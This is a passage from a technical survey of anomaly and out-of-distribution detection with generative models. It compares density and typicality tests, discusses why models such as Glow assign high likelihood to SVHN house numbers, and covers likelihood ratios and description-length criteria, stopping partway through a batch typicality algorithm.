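In the pump room, typicality can be checked by averaging the squared deviations across the sensors. If healthy readings follow a 100-dimensional standard Gaussian, this average should be about 1. It is only about 0.5 in the records with half of their values filled in, and an engineer who noticed this would suspect the data before concluding that the pump was running unusually well. It would be unreasonable to file a perfectly average pump's record as ordinary, even if the record doesn't justify shutting the pump down.

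This argument supports checking several statistics more strongly than checking the log-likelihood alone. A record in which 99 readings are exactly average and one is ten standard deviations too high has a squared distance of 100 from the centre. This gives it exactly the average log-density, so the typicality rule accepts it. The density rule also accepts it, because its limit on the squared distance for 95% coverage is 124.3. A histogram of the 100 readings would immediately show that the record is abnormal.

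Checking every symbol's frequency would solve the problem for a source with four letters. Pixels and sensor readings have too many possible values to check this way, so the engineer has to choose which averages to compare. Critics argue that choosing only the log-likelihood is arbitrary.

### Vowels's simulations and survey data

Vowels (2023), in *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal*, makes the case for typicality to psychologists and social scientists, who often use the Mahalanobis distance to find outliers. This is a point's distance from the mean, adjusted for the spread and correlation of the variables. For Gaussian data, rejecting points with a large Mahalanobis distance is the same as rejecting points with low density.

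Vowels begins with a 1952 US Air Force study by Gilbert Daniels, in which none of 4,063 men was close to average on all ten body measurements considered. If a quarter of men were close to average on each measurement, and the measurements were independent, only about one man in a million would be close on all ten. Body measurements are correlated, which makes such men more common, but evidently not common enough for one to appear among the 4,063.

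Vowels then compared the two detectors on simulated data. The first test had 125 points from a correlated two-dimensional Gaussian, plus a line of evenly spaced points running from −4 to 4 on the vertical axis. The detectors agreed on every point except one, which only typicality rejected. This is unsurprising because in two dimensions the negative log-density at the centre is only 1 nat below the entropy, and Vowels used a margin of 5. No point's density could be high enough for rejection, so the typicality rule could reject only low-density points, as a density rule does.

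The second test used 1,400 points in 20 dimensions, with 15 of them placed by hand very close to the mean. Typicality rejected all 15 and the Mahalanobis distance rejected none. Both detectors rejected some points far from the mean.

The result is correct, but it could have been calculated in advance. In 20 dimensions, the centre's negative log-density is 10 nats below the entropy, while that of ordinary samples has a standard deviation of about 3.2 nats. A typicality rule with any margin well below 10 nats will therefore reject points at the centre, whereas a rule that rejects only large distances never can. The test shows that typicality detects central outliers when they exist, but a simulation with hand-placed outliers can't show how often they occur in practice.

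For real data, Vowels used the Politics and Values survey from the LISS panel, a long-running Dutch household study. The data, from 2007 and 2008, covered 6,811 respondents and 58 variables, such as confidence in science and satisfaction with the economy. Vowels rescaled each variable to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and replaced missing answers with the variable's average. According to a footnote in Vowels's 2022 preprint, an average of 7.9% of answers were missing, and filling them in this way makes the demonstration more conservative because it moves respondents toward the mean.

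Vowels then chose D variables at random and averaged the respondents' distances from the mean, repeating this 1,000 times for each D from 3 to 58. The average distance was close to √D, as for a Gaussian, but slightly lower. Vowels attributes the difference to correlations between the answers and concludes that the effect also occurs in realistic data.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because once every variable has a standard deviation of 1, the average squared distance from the mean is D whatever the data look like. If all 58 answers were perfectly correlated and followed a bell curve, the average squared distance would still be 58, and the average distance would be about 6.1, not far below √58 (about 7.6). But many respondents would be close to the mean on every question, and there would be no shell.

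These cases differ in how much the distances vary. Vowels found that the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile was quite wide, and suggests that correlations and non-Gaussian answers are the cause. The survey respondents therefore form a thicker shell than 58 independent Gaussian variables would, and a typicality rule would need a wider margin to accept most of them.

Vowels did not test either detector on the survey. A natural use would be finding careless respondents. People who tick the middle box on every question may land unusually close to the average on many of them, and a density threshold would never flag them. Researchers would need survey data in which the careless respondents were already known to find out whether a typicality test catches such people without rejecting too many sincere moderates.

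## The case that the fitted model is at fault

The density rule and the typicality rule both require the right density for normal data. Nobody knows the true density of photographs, so a detector uses the density of a model fitted to examples. When a foreign image gets a higher density than normal images, some researchers blame the fit. They think a density threshold would work if the model were accurate, and that there would then be no reason to reject an input for scoring too high.

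### The 2018 finding

Two groups independently discovered that models give high likelihoods to some images from outside their training datasets. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) worked mainly with Glow, a normalizing flow. This kind of network turns an image into a list of Gaussian numbers by reversible steps, so its density has an exact formula. The group trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, then tested it on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits.

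The reported results are in bits per dimension, the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | CIFAR-10, new images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN, new images | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | FashionMNIST, new images | 2.958 |
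| FashionMNIST | MNIST (digits) | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST, new images | 1.262 |

The gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs is about one bit per value. Each image has 3,072 values, so the total gap is about 3,300 bits, or a factor of 10⁹⁹⁴ in likelihood. The whole histogram of house-number scores lay to the right of the CIFAR-10 histogram, so the gap was not caused by a few odd images. An image of one constant colour had a still higher likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

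The result also held for PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and the variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image to a short code and reconstructs it. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) measured the same failure as an AUROC. Glow scored 0.075, far worse than guessing, with CIFAR-10 as normal and SVHN as foreign, and a VAE scored 0.423 with clothing as normal and digits as foreign.

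The failure goes only one way, since a Glow model trained on house numbers (SVHN) correctly gives CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihoods. Nalisnick and colleagues noticed that the two datasets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's pixels vary less, by 11% to 21% depending on the colour channel. Compared with CIFAR-10 training data, house numbers therefore have about the right mean but too little variation, and a density threshold rejects such inputs last. Reducing the variation of any image by pulling its pixels toward grey also raised its likelihood.

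Yet the CIFAR-10 model never generates house numbers, which led Nalisnick and colleagues to propose their typical-set explanation in 2019. The explanation concerns the shape of the model's distribution and does not settle whether the true distribution of photographs has the same shape, though later authors often took it to be about the data.

### Disjoint supports

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that the true distribution does not have that shape. They think it reasonable to assume that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have disjoint supports, meaning that no image could come from both distributions, since nobody would expect to draw an SVHN house number from the true CIFAR-10 distribution even with infinitely many samples. A perfect model of CIFAR-10 would then give every house number a density of zero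 and every CIFAR-10 image a positive density. A density threshold just above zero would separate them with an AUROC of 1.

If that is right, the high likelihood the fitted model assigns to house numbers is an error. The argument also holds whatever units are used, because a change of units cannot give positive density to a point that had none. Zhang and colleagues make this point in reply to Le Lan and Dinh, who argued in 2020 that such changes of coordinates limit the use of density for finding anomalies.

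Zhang and colleagues also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice of region. They defend their assumption that the supports of the two datasets do not overlap by arguing that, if they did, no detector could separate the datasets perfectly, and a wrong model might detect better than a perfect one. To show that a wrong model can do better, they treated a published Glow model as the true source of normal data and trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples. With celebrity faces from CelebA as the foreign inputs, the true density had an AUROC of 0.96 and the smaller Glow had 0.98.

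These consequences are less damaging than they sound. An overlap can be so slight that the unavoidable errors never occur in practice. A wrong model can beat the right one because the best ranking also depends on where the foreign inputs fall. The case for disjoint supports therefore rests mostly on the intuition about house numbers, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test it.

### How small an error is enough

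Glow can give high likelihood to foreign images even though its samples look reasonable and its likelihoods on new CIFAR-10 images were competitive in 2018. Zhang and colleagues use an example to show how both can be true. In it, the true distribution gives equal probability to each of a million items, so each has a log-likelihood of −13.8155 nats. Foreign inputs come from a separate set of 10,000 items that have zero probability under the true distribution.

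Suppose a fitted model moves 1% of the probability from the real items to the foreign ones. Each foreign item then has probability 0.01/10,000, or 10⁻⁶, while each real item has 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. Every foreign item is slightly more probable than every real one, so the AUROC of a density threshold drops from 1 to 0. But 99% of the model's samples are still real items, and the average log-likelihood of real data falls by only 0.01 nats.

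The foreign set matters only through its size. If it is smaller, an even smaller error will do:

| Foreign items | Share of probability moved | Fall in average log-likelihood of real items |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 nats |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.0001 nats |

The Glow figures allow a rough estimate of the scale for images. If a model's score on the kind of data it was trained on approximates that data's entropy, there are about 2⁶³¹⁹ typical house numbers and 2¹⁰⁶⁴¹ typical CIFAR-10 photographs. A model that gave house numbers 10⁻¹³⁰¹ of the total probability would make each one as probable as a typical photograph. By the same estimate, the Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gives house numbers about 10⁻³⁰⁷ in total, which is enough to make each one far more probable than a typical photograph, but too little for one ever to appear among the samples or for any measurement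 of average likelihood to detect the error.

However, the same arithmetic applies to the true distribution. CIFAR-10 includes trucks, and some trucks have numbers painted on the side. If one photograph in a billion were a tight crop of such a number, and these crops varied no more than house numbers do, their true density would be far higher than that of an ordinary photograph. A perfect model would then fail in the same way as Glow. So the disjoint-support argument holds only if the probability of such pictures is zero, or so close to zero that the difference has no practical meaning, and one in a billion is not close enough.

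### Why training does not correct the error

Maximum-likelihood training penalizes a model without limit for giving zero density to a training example, but hardly at all for spreading a little probability over regions with no examples. Zhang and colleagues point out that this favours models that spread probability too widely, which makes it hard to learn where the support of the data ends.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, prove that for any model with bounded density and any finite list of foreign images, there is another model that gives every training example exactly the same density and gives the foreign images arbitrarily high density. The proof keeps the density unchanged in tiny balls around the training examples and moves the rest of the probability into tiny balls around the foreign images. The resulting model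 would be useless on new photographs, because it gives nearly all of them zero density. But it has the same training score as the original, so the training score alone cannot determine which foreign images get a high likelihood. That depends on what kind of function the network learns most easily.

Retraining experiments suggest that the same networks can model clothing almost as well without assigning higher likelihoods to digits. Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, to raise the likelihood of clothing while lowering that of digits. The AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of new clothing images fell only from −1,550 to −1,562.

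This is good evidence that the error is avoidable, but it doesn't give the engineer a detector for unknown faults, since the training used examples of the foreign data. In a similar experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to separate CIFAR-10 from celebrity faces, but it still gave house numbers about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

### What normalizing flows learn from images

Kirichenko and colleagues also explain why flows make this particular error. Flows such as Glow and RealNVP pass an image through a series of coupling layers. Each layer hides part of the image, often every second pixel in a checkerboard pattern, and a neural network uses the visible pixels to calculate a shift t and a scale s for each hidden one. The layer then replaces the hidden value x with

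(x + t) · exp(s)

and the sum of the s values goes into the log-likelihood. A large s therefore raises the likelihood, but it also magnifies whatever is left of x + t, and the Gaussian at the end of the flow penalizes large values. The network can afford a large s only where −t is close to x, which means where it has predicted the hidden pixel accurately. As a result, the images with the highest likelihoods are the ones whose pixels are easiest to predict.

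Usually the easiest way to predict a pixel is to look at its neighbours, and this works for almost any picture. A RealNVP trained only on images of clothing predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well. The scale was largest in patches of a single colour, where a pixel surrounded by black is almost certain to be black. Digits on a black background and smooth house-number plates have many such patches.

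To test this explanation, Kirichenko and colleagues put a bottleneck in the prediction networks so that they could not simply copy neighbouring pixels. The clothing model then gave clothing higher likelihoods than digits. A similar change to a model of celebrity faces narrowed the gap between house numbers and faces, but house numbers still received slightly higher likelihoods.

They had more success using 1,792 features from EfficientNet, an image classifier trained on labelled photographs, instead of pixels. With CIFAR-10 as normal and SVHN as foreign, RealNVP's AUROC rose from 0.06 to 0.73. With faces as normal, it rose from 0.06 to almost 1. The features have more than half as many dimensions as the pixels, so high dimension alone cannot explain the failure on pixels. This doesn't contradict the Gaussian calculation, which shows only that a dense, nearly empty interior exists. Whether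 foreign inputs fall in that interior depends on how the detector represents them.

*Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks* (Schirrmeister et al., 2020) found further evidence that local detail dominates the likelihood. The experiment combined two images by taking the strength of each spatial frequency from one and its position from the other. People recognize the objects from the image that supplied the positions, but Glow's likelihood for the combined image had a correlation above 0.8 with its likelihood for the image that supplied the strengths, and below 0.05 with its likelihood for the other.

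They also trained separate Glow models on CIFAR-10, SVHN and two other photograph collections. Every pair of models ranked images in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation above 0.96. If the supports were disjoint and the models accurate, the CIFAR-10 and SVHN models should each assign higher probability to their own dataset. Instead, both rank smooth images above detailed ones. This also explains why the failure occurs in only one direction. The SVHN model detects CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.98, apparently because they contain more detail rather than because they don't look like house numbers.

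Retrained models sometimes disagree. Choi and colleagues trained five Glow models on CIFAR-10 from different starting points and scored each image by the mean of the models' log-likelihoods minus their variance. This raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.075 to 1.00, which suggests that the models disagreed much more about those images than about CIFAR-10 images. But Nalisnick and colleagues averaged the likelihoods of five Glow models and saw almost no change, and others have failed to reproduce the variance result with different models. The networks seem to share most of the error, so training more of them does not reliably fix it.

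Glow also fails a direct check of its fit. If it described CIFAR-10 perfectly, it would turn the photographs into samples from a 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, about 55.4 from the centre. Choi and colleagues found average distances between 42 and 54 for CIFAR-10, SVHN and celebrity faces. Even the images Glow was trained on therefore lie, on average, closer to the centre than the shell containing the model's samples.

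### The same failure in a plain Gaussian

So far the evidence comes from neural networks, so it is natural to ask whether a simpler model would avoid the problem. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, tried the simplest candidate, a single Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the training images. It did even worse than the networks on house numbers:

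| Normal data | Foreign data | AUROC, plain Gaussian | AUROC, deep model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| CelebA (faces) | SVHN | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| TinyImageNet (varied photographs) | SVHN | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.77 | 0.88 |

All these figures come from one-sided likelihood tests. The deep models predict pixels one at a time, as PixelCNN does. Since the Gaussian fails on the same pairs of datasets, Wang and colleagues doubt that a defect of deep networks causes the failures. They think the geometry of high-dimensional probability may explain them better.

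A Gaussian can capture the similarity between neighbouring pixels even though it has no coupling layers. Overall brightness usually varies a lot between photographs, while the differences between neighbouring pixels vary little. The fitted Gaussian is therefore very narrow in the many directions that describe fine detail. A smooth image has almost no fine detail, so it lies near the centre in all of those directions and gets a high density. Schirrmeister and colleagues measured the difference between each pixel and the average of its surroundings, and found that these differences were most tightly concentrated around zero in SVHN.

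The result is strong evidence against blaming deep networks in particular, but much weaker evidence against blaming misfit, because a Gaussian is also a bad model of photographs. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) reports 4.70 bits per dimension for a Gaussian on CIFAR-10 and 3.00 for the best network in its comparison, a difference of about 5,200 bits per image. A Gaussian also has positive density everywhere, so it cannot represent a distribution with limited support. If Zhang and colleagues are right about the supports, the Gaussian was bound to give house numbers too much density.

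The typical-set explanation is correct for the Gaussian itself, though, because house numbers fall toward its interior, where density is high but there are almost no samples. Both explanations can therefore be true of the model. They conflict only over whether the distribution of real photographs also has such an interior.

### Tests with a known density

Wang and colleagues set up a case where they nearly knew the true density, which makes it easier to tell whether the fitted model is at fault. They trained a VAE on CIFAR-10, treated it as the true source of normal data, and drew 80,000 samples from it to train other models. To make foreign inputs, they set half of the VAE's random code to zero before generating each image. These images are less varied than ordinary samples and tend to have a higher density under the VAE.

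PixelCNN++ also gave these foreign images higher likelihoods than the normal ones, as the true density does. A one-sided test would therefore fail here even with a perfect model, so misfit is not necessary for the failure. But Wang and colleagues chose foreign images that the true source could produce, whereas Zhang and colleagues deny that the source of CIFAR-10 could produce house numbers. The experiment shows that foreign-looking images can have high density, but it doesn't show that house numbers do.

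The same experiment included an energy-based model, a network that scores images without requiring the scores to add up to a known total. Its scores for normal and foreign images overlapped much more than the true densities did. When Wang and colleagues trained this kind of model on the real CIFAR-10, its AUROC against house numbers was 0.529, close to guessing, while Glow's is below 0.1. At least one of the two models must therefore be far off about the relative density of house numbers. Wang and colleagues conclude that there is too little data to settle which order is correct.

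A better fit doesn't always improve detection, though one might expect it to if misfit were to blame. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels, with fully connected ones. The new model fitted clothing images much worse, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9, yet its AUROC against digits rose from 0.15 to 0.81. This is consistent with the small-shift example, in which the error that ruins detection barely changes the average likelihood. The misfit explanation is therefore hard to refute, since its defenders can attribute any failure of a well-fitted model to an error too small to measure.

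The failure also occurs in models newer than those of 2018. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports severe failures with the Diffusion Transformer, a newer image generator, and *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still treats the high likelihood of foreign data as a limit on likelihood-based detection. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, gets a flow to rank normal images above foreign ones without retraining it, by disturbing each image more strongly the less it resembles a stored set of normal examples. The ranking stays correct even when the flow receives only meaningless noise in place of the image. The comparison with the stored examples must therefore be mostly responsible for the correct ranking, and the flow's density is as inaccurate as before.

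## Whether the most probable points should be excluded

The density rule accepts the all-heads sequence and the typicality rule rejects it, even though the probabilities of the coin tosses are known exactly. Better models would therefore not settle whether a detector should accept that sequence. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures on images to badly fitted models, but they also argue that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary.

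### The swap argument

A coin that lands heads 75% of the time has an entropy of 0.811 bits per toss, so a run of 100 tosses with exactly 75 heads has the average negative log-likelihood, 81.1 bits. The most probable run, all heads, has only 41.5 bits. With a margin of 0.13 bits per toss, the typical set consists of the runs with 17 to 33 tails. It contains 95.1% of the probability but excludes the all-heads run.

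Zhang and colleagues replace one run in the typical set, 75 heads followed by 25 tails, with the run of all heads. The new set has as many members as the old one and is slightly more probable, because all heads is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times as probable as the run it replaces. If the typical set is a good definition of normal data because it is small and has nearly all the probability, then the new set is at least as good, even though it includes all heads and excludes a run with the expected number of heads.

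One swap adds only about 3 × 10⁻¹³ to the set's probability, but many such swaps are possible. About 1.65 × 10¹⁸ runs have 16 tails or fewer, and the typical set contains more than 100 million times as many runs with 33 tails. Adding all the runs with 16 tails or fewer and removing an equal number with 33 tails raises the set's probability from 95.1% to 97.2% without changing its size. The result is the smallest set with that probability, so repeated swapping produces the same kind of set as the density rule.

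The argument is correct about size and probability. The typical set differs from other small sets in that its members are roughly equally probable, and Zhang and colleagues see no reason why a detector should need that. Defenders of typicality also argue that a normal input should match the average statistics of real samples, but they still have to choose the statistics. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* illustrates this with the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian. Its distance from the mean is abnormal, but the average of its coordinates is 0, exactly as expected. Conversely, a pump record in which all 100 readings are one standard deviation too high has a typical squared distance from the centre, 100, but its average reading is ten standard errors above the expected value.

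### A blind spot for every score

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on any detector that reduces each input to one score, such as its log-likelihood. If different inputs can share a score, there is some foreign distribution that the detector rejects exactly as often as it rejects normal data, whatever the threshold. Its AUROC against that distribution is therefore 0.5.

The proof builds the foreign distribution from the normal one. It groups the inputs by score, then makes some inputs in each group more probable and others less probable while keeping the group's total probability the same. This changes the distribution of the inputs but not the distribution of their scores, so any range of scores that the detector rejects contains the same share of foreign inputs as of normal ones.

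For a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, the points that share a log-density form a circle around the centre. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, each sample moves along its circle to the line where the two coordinates are equal. This reduces every circle to at most two points and turns the cloud of samples into a line, but no sample's log-density changes. The typicality rule can't distinguish the line from the cloud either, because its score is the distance between a sample's log-density and the average log-density.

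A source that tosses the 75% coin 100 times and then sorts the results, heads first, can produce only 101 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible runs. A person who saw two or three of these runs would know that something was wrong. But sorting does not change the number of heads, so every test based on likelihood rejects sorted runs exactly as often as unsorted ones.

The theorem covers much existing work, since most likelihood-based detectors use only one or a few numbers per input, according to *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. It can't be used to choose between density and typicality, because both have blind spots. It also does not show how often a foreign source in the blind spot would turn up in practice. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can call one test better than another without saying which foreign inputs matter.

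### Foreign inputs that favour a two-sided test

The typicality rule needs foreign inputs that vary less than normal data. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, give the simplest example. Normal data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and foreign data follow one with the same mean but a small standard deviation ε. Under a perfect model of the normal data, the average log-density is

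−½ log 2π − ½ for normal data, and −½ log 2π − ε²/2 for foreign data

so the foreign data score higher. Zhang and Wischik regard this as elementary statistics rather than a paradox of deep learning. In their view a low density is a sound reason to call a point an outlier, but whether a point came from some other distribution is a separate matter, since the other distribution may produce no outliers at all.

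The difference is at most half a nat in one dimension, which is too small to be useful for a single input, but it can reach 50 nats in 100 dimensions. The table gives the share of foreign inputs that each of three rules detects in 100 dimensions at a 5% false-alarm rate. The two-sided rule splits its false alarms equally between the two ends.

| Standard deviation of foreign inputs | Reject low density | Reject both ends | Reject high density |
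|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | almost 0% | 87% | 93% |
| 0.9 | 0.05% | 29% | 41% |
| 1.1 | 40% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 1.2 | 83% | 75% | almost 0% |

The two-sided rule is close to the best in every row, though never the best, while each one-sided rule fails completely on half of the cases. The two-sided rule is a sensible choice for an engineer who doesn't know whether the next fault will add or remove variation. An engineer who is confident that faults add variation should use the density rule, to avoid false alarms on the most probable points.

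For ordinary tables of measurements, excluding the most probable points seems to do more harm than good. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) compares a typicality test with a plain likelihood test using the same normalizing flow, and the typicality test does worse on every aggregate measure. The one exception is the "yeast" dataset, where the plain test has an AUROC below 0.5 and typicality improves it by about 8%. Anomalies in such tables rarely have higher density than normal data, so an upper limit on density usually catches few of them.

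### Likelihood ratios against a background model

If the engineer knew the density q of foreign inputs, the Neyman–Pearson lemma would justify using the ratio q(x)/p(x) to decide whether to reject the most probable points. Since q is unknown, researchers replace it with a background model. Zhang and Wischik show that many seemingly unrelated detectors differ only in their choice of this model. It may be fitted to a large collection of miscellaneous images or to corrupted training data, or it may model only small patches of each image. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024), which applies the same framework to language models, notes that the plain likelihood test is the case where the background model is uniform.

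In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) developed their background model for bacterial DNA. A program that identifies bacteria from short stretches of DNA should flag any stretch from an uncatalogued class. They trained a network on ten classes known before 2011 and tested it on classes discovered after 2016. Likelihood alone had an AUROC of only 0.626, largely because it varied with the share of G and C bases in a sequence, which can be similar in unrelated bacteria.

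They then trained a second network on the same sequences after replacing some of the bases at random, typically 10% to 20%. These replacements damage the patterns specific to the known classes, but the second network can still learn the general composition. Subtracting its log-likelihood from the first network's raised the AUROC to 0.755. On images, the same method raised it from 0.089 to 0.994 for clothing against digits, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. Ren and colleagues used other foreign data to choose settings such as the replacement rate, so an engineer with no foreign examples might not do as well.

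Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, use a lossless image compressor as the background model. A compressed file of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−L), so their score is

−log₂ p(x) − L(x)

and a high score means that the compressor describes the image more briefly than the model does. They began with an experiment on random noise. Averaging the noise over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single colour, steadily raised its likelihood under a Glow model of CIFAR-10. Single-colour images are about as close as such a model comes to a most probable point, and likelihood alone detected them with an AUROC of 0.024. The compressor needs very few bits for them, and the corrected score reached 1.000. For house numbers the AUROC rose from 0.083 to 0.950.

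The correction helps less when foreign images are about as complex as normal ones. It raised Glow's AUROC for CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs of other objects, from 0.582 to 0.736, but lowered PixelCNN++'s AUROC for the varied photographs of TinyImageNet from 0.642 to 0.589. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) also objects that there may be no suitable compressor for less standard kinds of data.

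*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) offers an explanation of why ratios work. The average log-likelihood that a model P gives to samples from a foreign source Q is

−H(Q) − D(Q‖P)

where H(Q) is the entropy of Q, and D(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly P describes Q. A very simple foreign source can therefore score higher than normal data even though the model describes it badly. A two-headed coin has an entropy of 0, and its divergence from the 75% coin is 41.5 bits over 100 tosses. The total, 41.5 bits, is far below the 81.1 bits of normal runs. Subtracting the log-likelihood under a background model R cancels H(Q) and leaves D(Q‖R) − D(Q‖P), so what matters is whether P or R describes the foreign source better. If neither describes it well, the ratio can still go wrong.

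Ratios also have the advantage that they don't depend on the coordinates used to represent the data. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that the density rule and the typicality rule do, even when the model is perfect. An invertible change of coordinates loses no information about an input, but it divides the density at each point by the local change in volume. A suitable change turns almost any distribution into a uniform one on a cube, where every point has the same density and neither rule can separate normal points from abnormal ones. Stretching a single coordinate by the right amounts can produce nearly any ranking of the points. A change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal point and an abnormal one while the distribution as a whole remains a standard Gaussian. A ratio of two densities stays the same because both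 are divided by the same factor. Zhang and colleagues answer that no change of coordinates can bring a point into the support of normal data. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding the slightest Gaussian noise to the images makes the supports overlap, and they distrust intuitions about supports because intuition does so badly on the Gaussian shell. Zhang and colleagues' answer also protects the density rule only against inputs that the normal source could never produce, which don't include the centre of a Gaussian.

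### Descriptions shorter than the model's code

Zhang and colleagues remove the run of 75 heads followed by 25 tails from the typical set, but it is a strange example of an ordinary sequence. Most people would be at least as suspicious of it as of all heads. Both runs can be described in a few words, whereas a real run of tosses cannot, which suggests a criterion that rejects both.

The idea comes from the theory of randomness that Andrey Kolmogorov and Per Martin-Löf developed. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it. An infinite sequence of fair coin tosses counts as random if no opening stretch can be printed by a program much shorter than the stretch itself. A random sequence also passes every standard test of probability, including that its share of heads approaches one half.

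Høst-Madsen, Sabeti and Walton (2017), in *Data Discovery and Anomaly Detection Using Atypicality*, extend this to other sources. The best code for a known source spends about −log₂ p(x) bits on a sequence x. They call x atypical if another code can describe it in fewer bits, including the bits needed to signal the change of code. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so they use general-purpose compression codes.

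One such code states the number of heads and then which of the runs with that many heads occurred. Another keeps separate counts for the tosses that follow a head and those that follow a tail, so it can take advantage of order. For the 75% coin, the lengths in bits before any announcement are:

| Run of 100 tosses | Code for the 75% coin | Code that counts heads | Code that uses the previous toss |
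|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 41.5 | 6.7 | 7.6 |
| 75 heads, then 25 tails | 81.1 | 84.3 | 18.1 |
| A well-mixed run with 75 heads | 81.1 | 84.3 | about 87 |

Either general code detects that the all-heads run is abnormal, but only the one that uses the previous toss detects the sorted run, which is in the typical set. Neither code saves any bits on the well-mixed run. In the swap argument, all runs with 75 heads are interchangeable because they have the same probability, but their shortest descriptions differ greatly in length.

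Rejecting runs with short descriptions causes few false alarms. If a run's description has L bits and is at least k bits shorter than the code for the coin, the run's probability is at most 2^(−k) × 2^(−L). For any code that can be decoded unambiguously, the values of 2^(−L) over all runs sum to at most 1. Runs that save at least k bits therefore have a total probability of at most 2^(−k), which is less than one in a million when k is 20.

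With the code that counts heads, Høst-Madsen and colleagues arrive at a simple rule. A run of n tosses with a share p̂ of heads is atypical if

n D(p̂‖p) > τ + 1.5 log₂ n

where D(p̂‖p) is the divergence per toss between a coin with that share of heads and the normal coin, and τ is roughly the number of bits needed to announce an atypical run. If the engineer expects about one run in 1,000 to be atypical, τ is about 10, and the right-hand side is about 20 bits for 100 tosses. For the 75% coin, the rule then rejects runs with 95 heads or more and runs with 50 or fewer. This is a two-sided test, but its limits come from the cost of the description instead of a margin around the entropy.

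The term 1.5 log₂ n matters when someone searches a long record for unusual stretches. Part of it accounts for the bits needed to state how long the stretch is. Høst-Madsen and colleagues prove that if the term were only 0.5 log₂ n, every toss of a fair coin would, with probability 1, belong to some atypical stretch. With 1.5 log₂ n, a large enough τ makes that probability arbitrarily small.

The comparison also needs both code lengths. Suppose the normal coin lands heads a third of the time and a foreign coin two thirds of the time. Both have an entropy of 0.92 bits per toss, so their runs compress to the same size, and a detector that compared only compressed sizes would miss the change. The normal coin's code length reveals it, because that code uses 1.25 bits per toss on the foreign runs. If the normal coin is fair, its code gives every run of 100 tosses the same length, so 100 heads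 can be detected only by its short description.

The criterion still misses some anomalies, and which ones it misses depends on the codes available. A source that always repeats one well-mixed run would pass the first time the run appears, since that run has no short description. Høst-Madsen and colleagues accept this and argue that an anomaly that leaves no structure in the data cannot be detected from the data anyway. Photographs are harder than coin tosses because a practical compressor can exploit only some kinds of structure. Serrà and colleagues also think the original implementation relies on assumptions too specific to carry over easily to deep generative models.

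The description-length criterion doesn't always exclude the most probable point. With the 90% coin, the rule accepts all heads because encoding it takes 15.2 bits, which is below the 20-bit limit. A typical set with a margin of 0.2 bits per toss excludes it. If 1% of normal runs came from a two-headed coin, an accurate model would encode all heads in less than 7 bits, and no other description could be enough shorter for the rule to reject it. All heads is suspicious under the 75% coin because it can be described in far fewer bits than its probability implies.

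## Typicality tests on batches of inputs

In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues turned the definition of the typical set into a test for batches, because the law of large numbers applies more directly to a batch of photographs than to a single photograph. The test is used to determine whether M inputs from one source came from the same source as the training data.

Batches like this are common. An engineer, for example, usually has a pump's last ten records. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) lists unusual galaxy clusters and particle physics among the uses of batch detection.

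### The algorithm

The test needs a trained model, its training data and some normal examples held back from training.

1. Average the negative log-likelihood over the training data. This is the estimate of the entropy, Ĥ.
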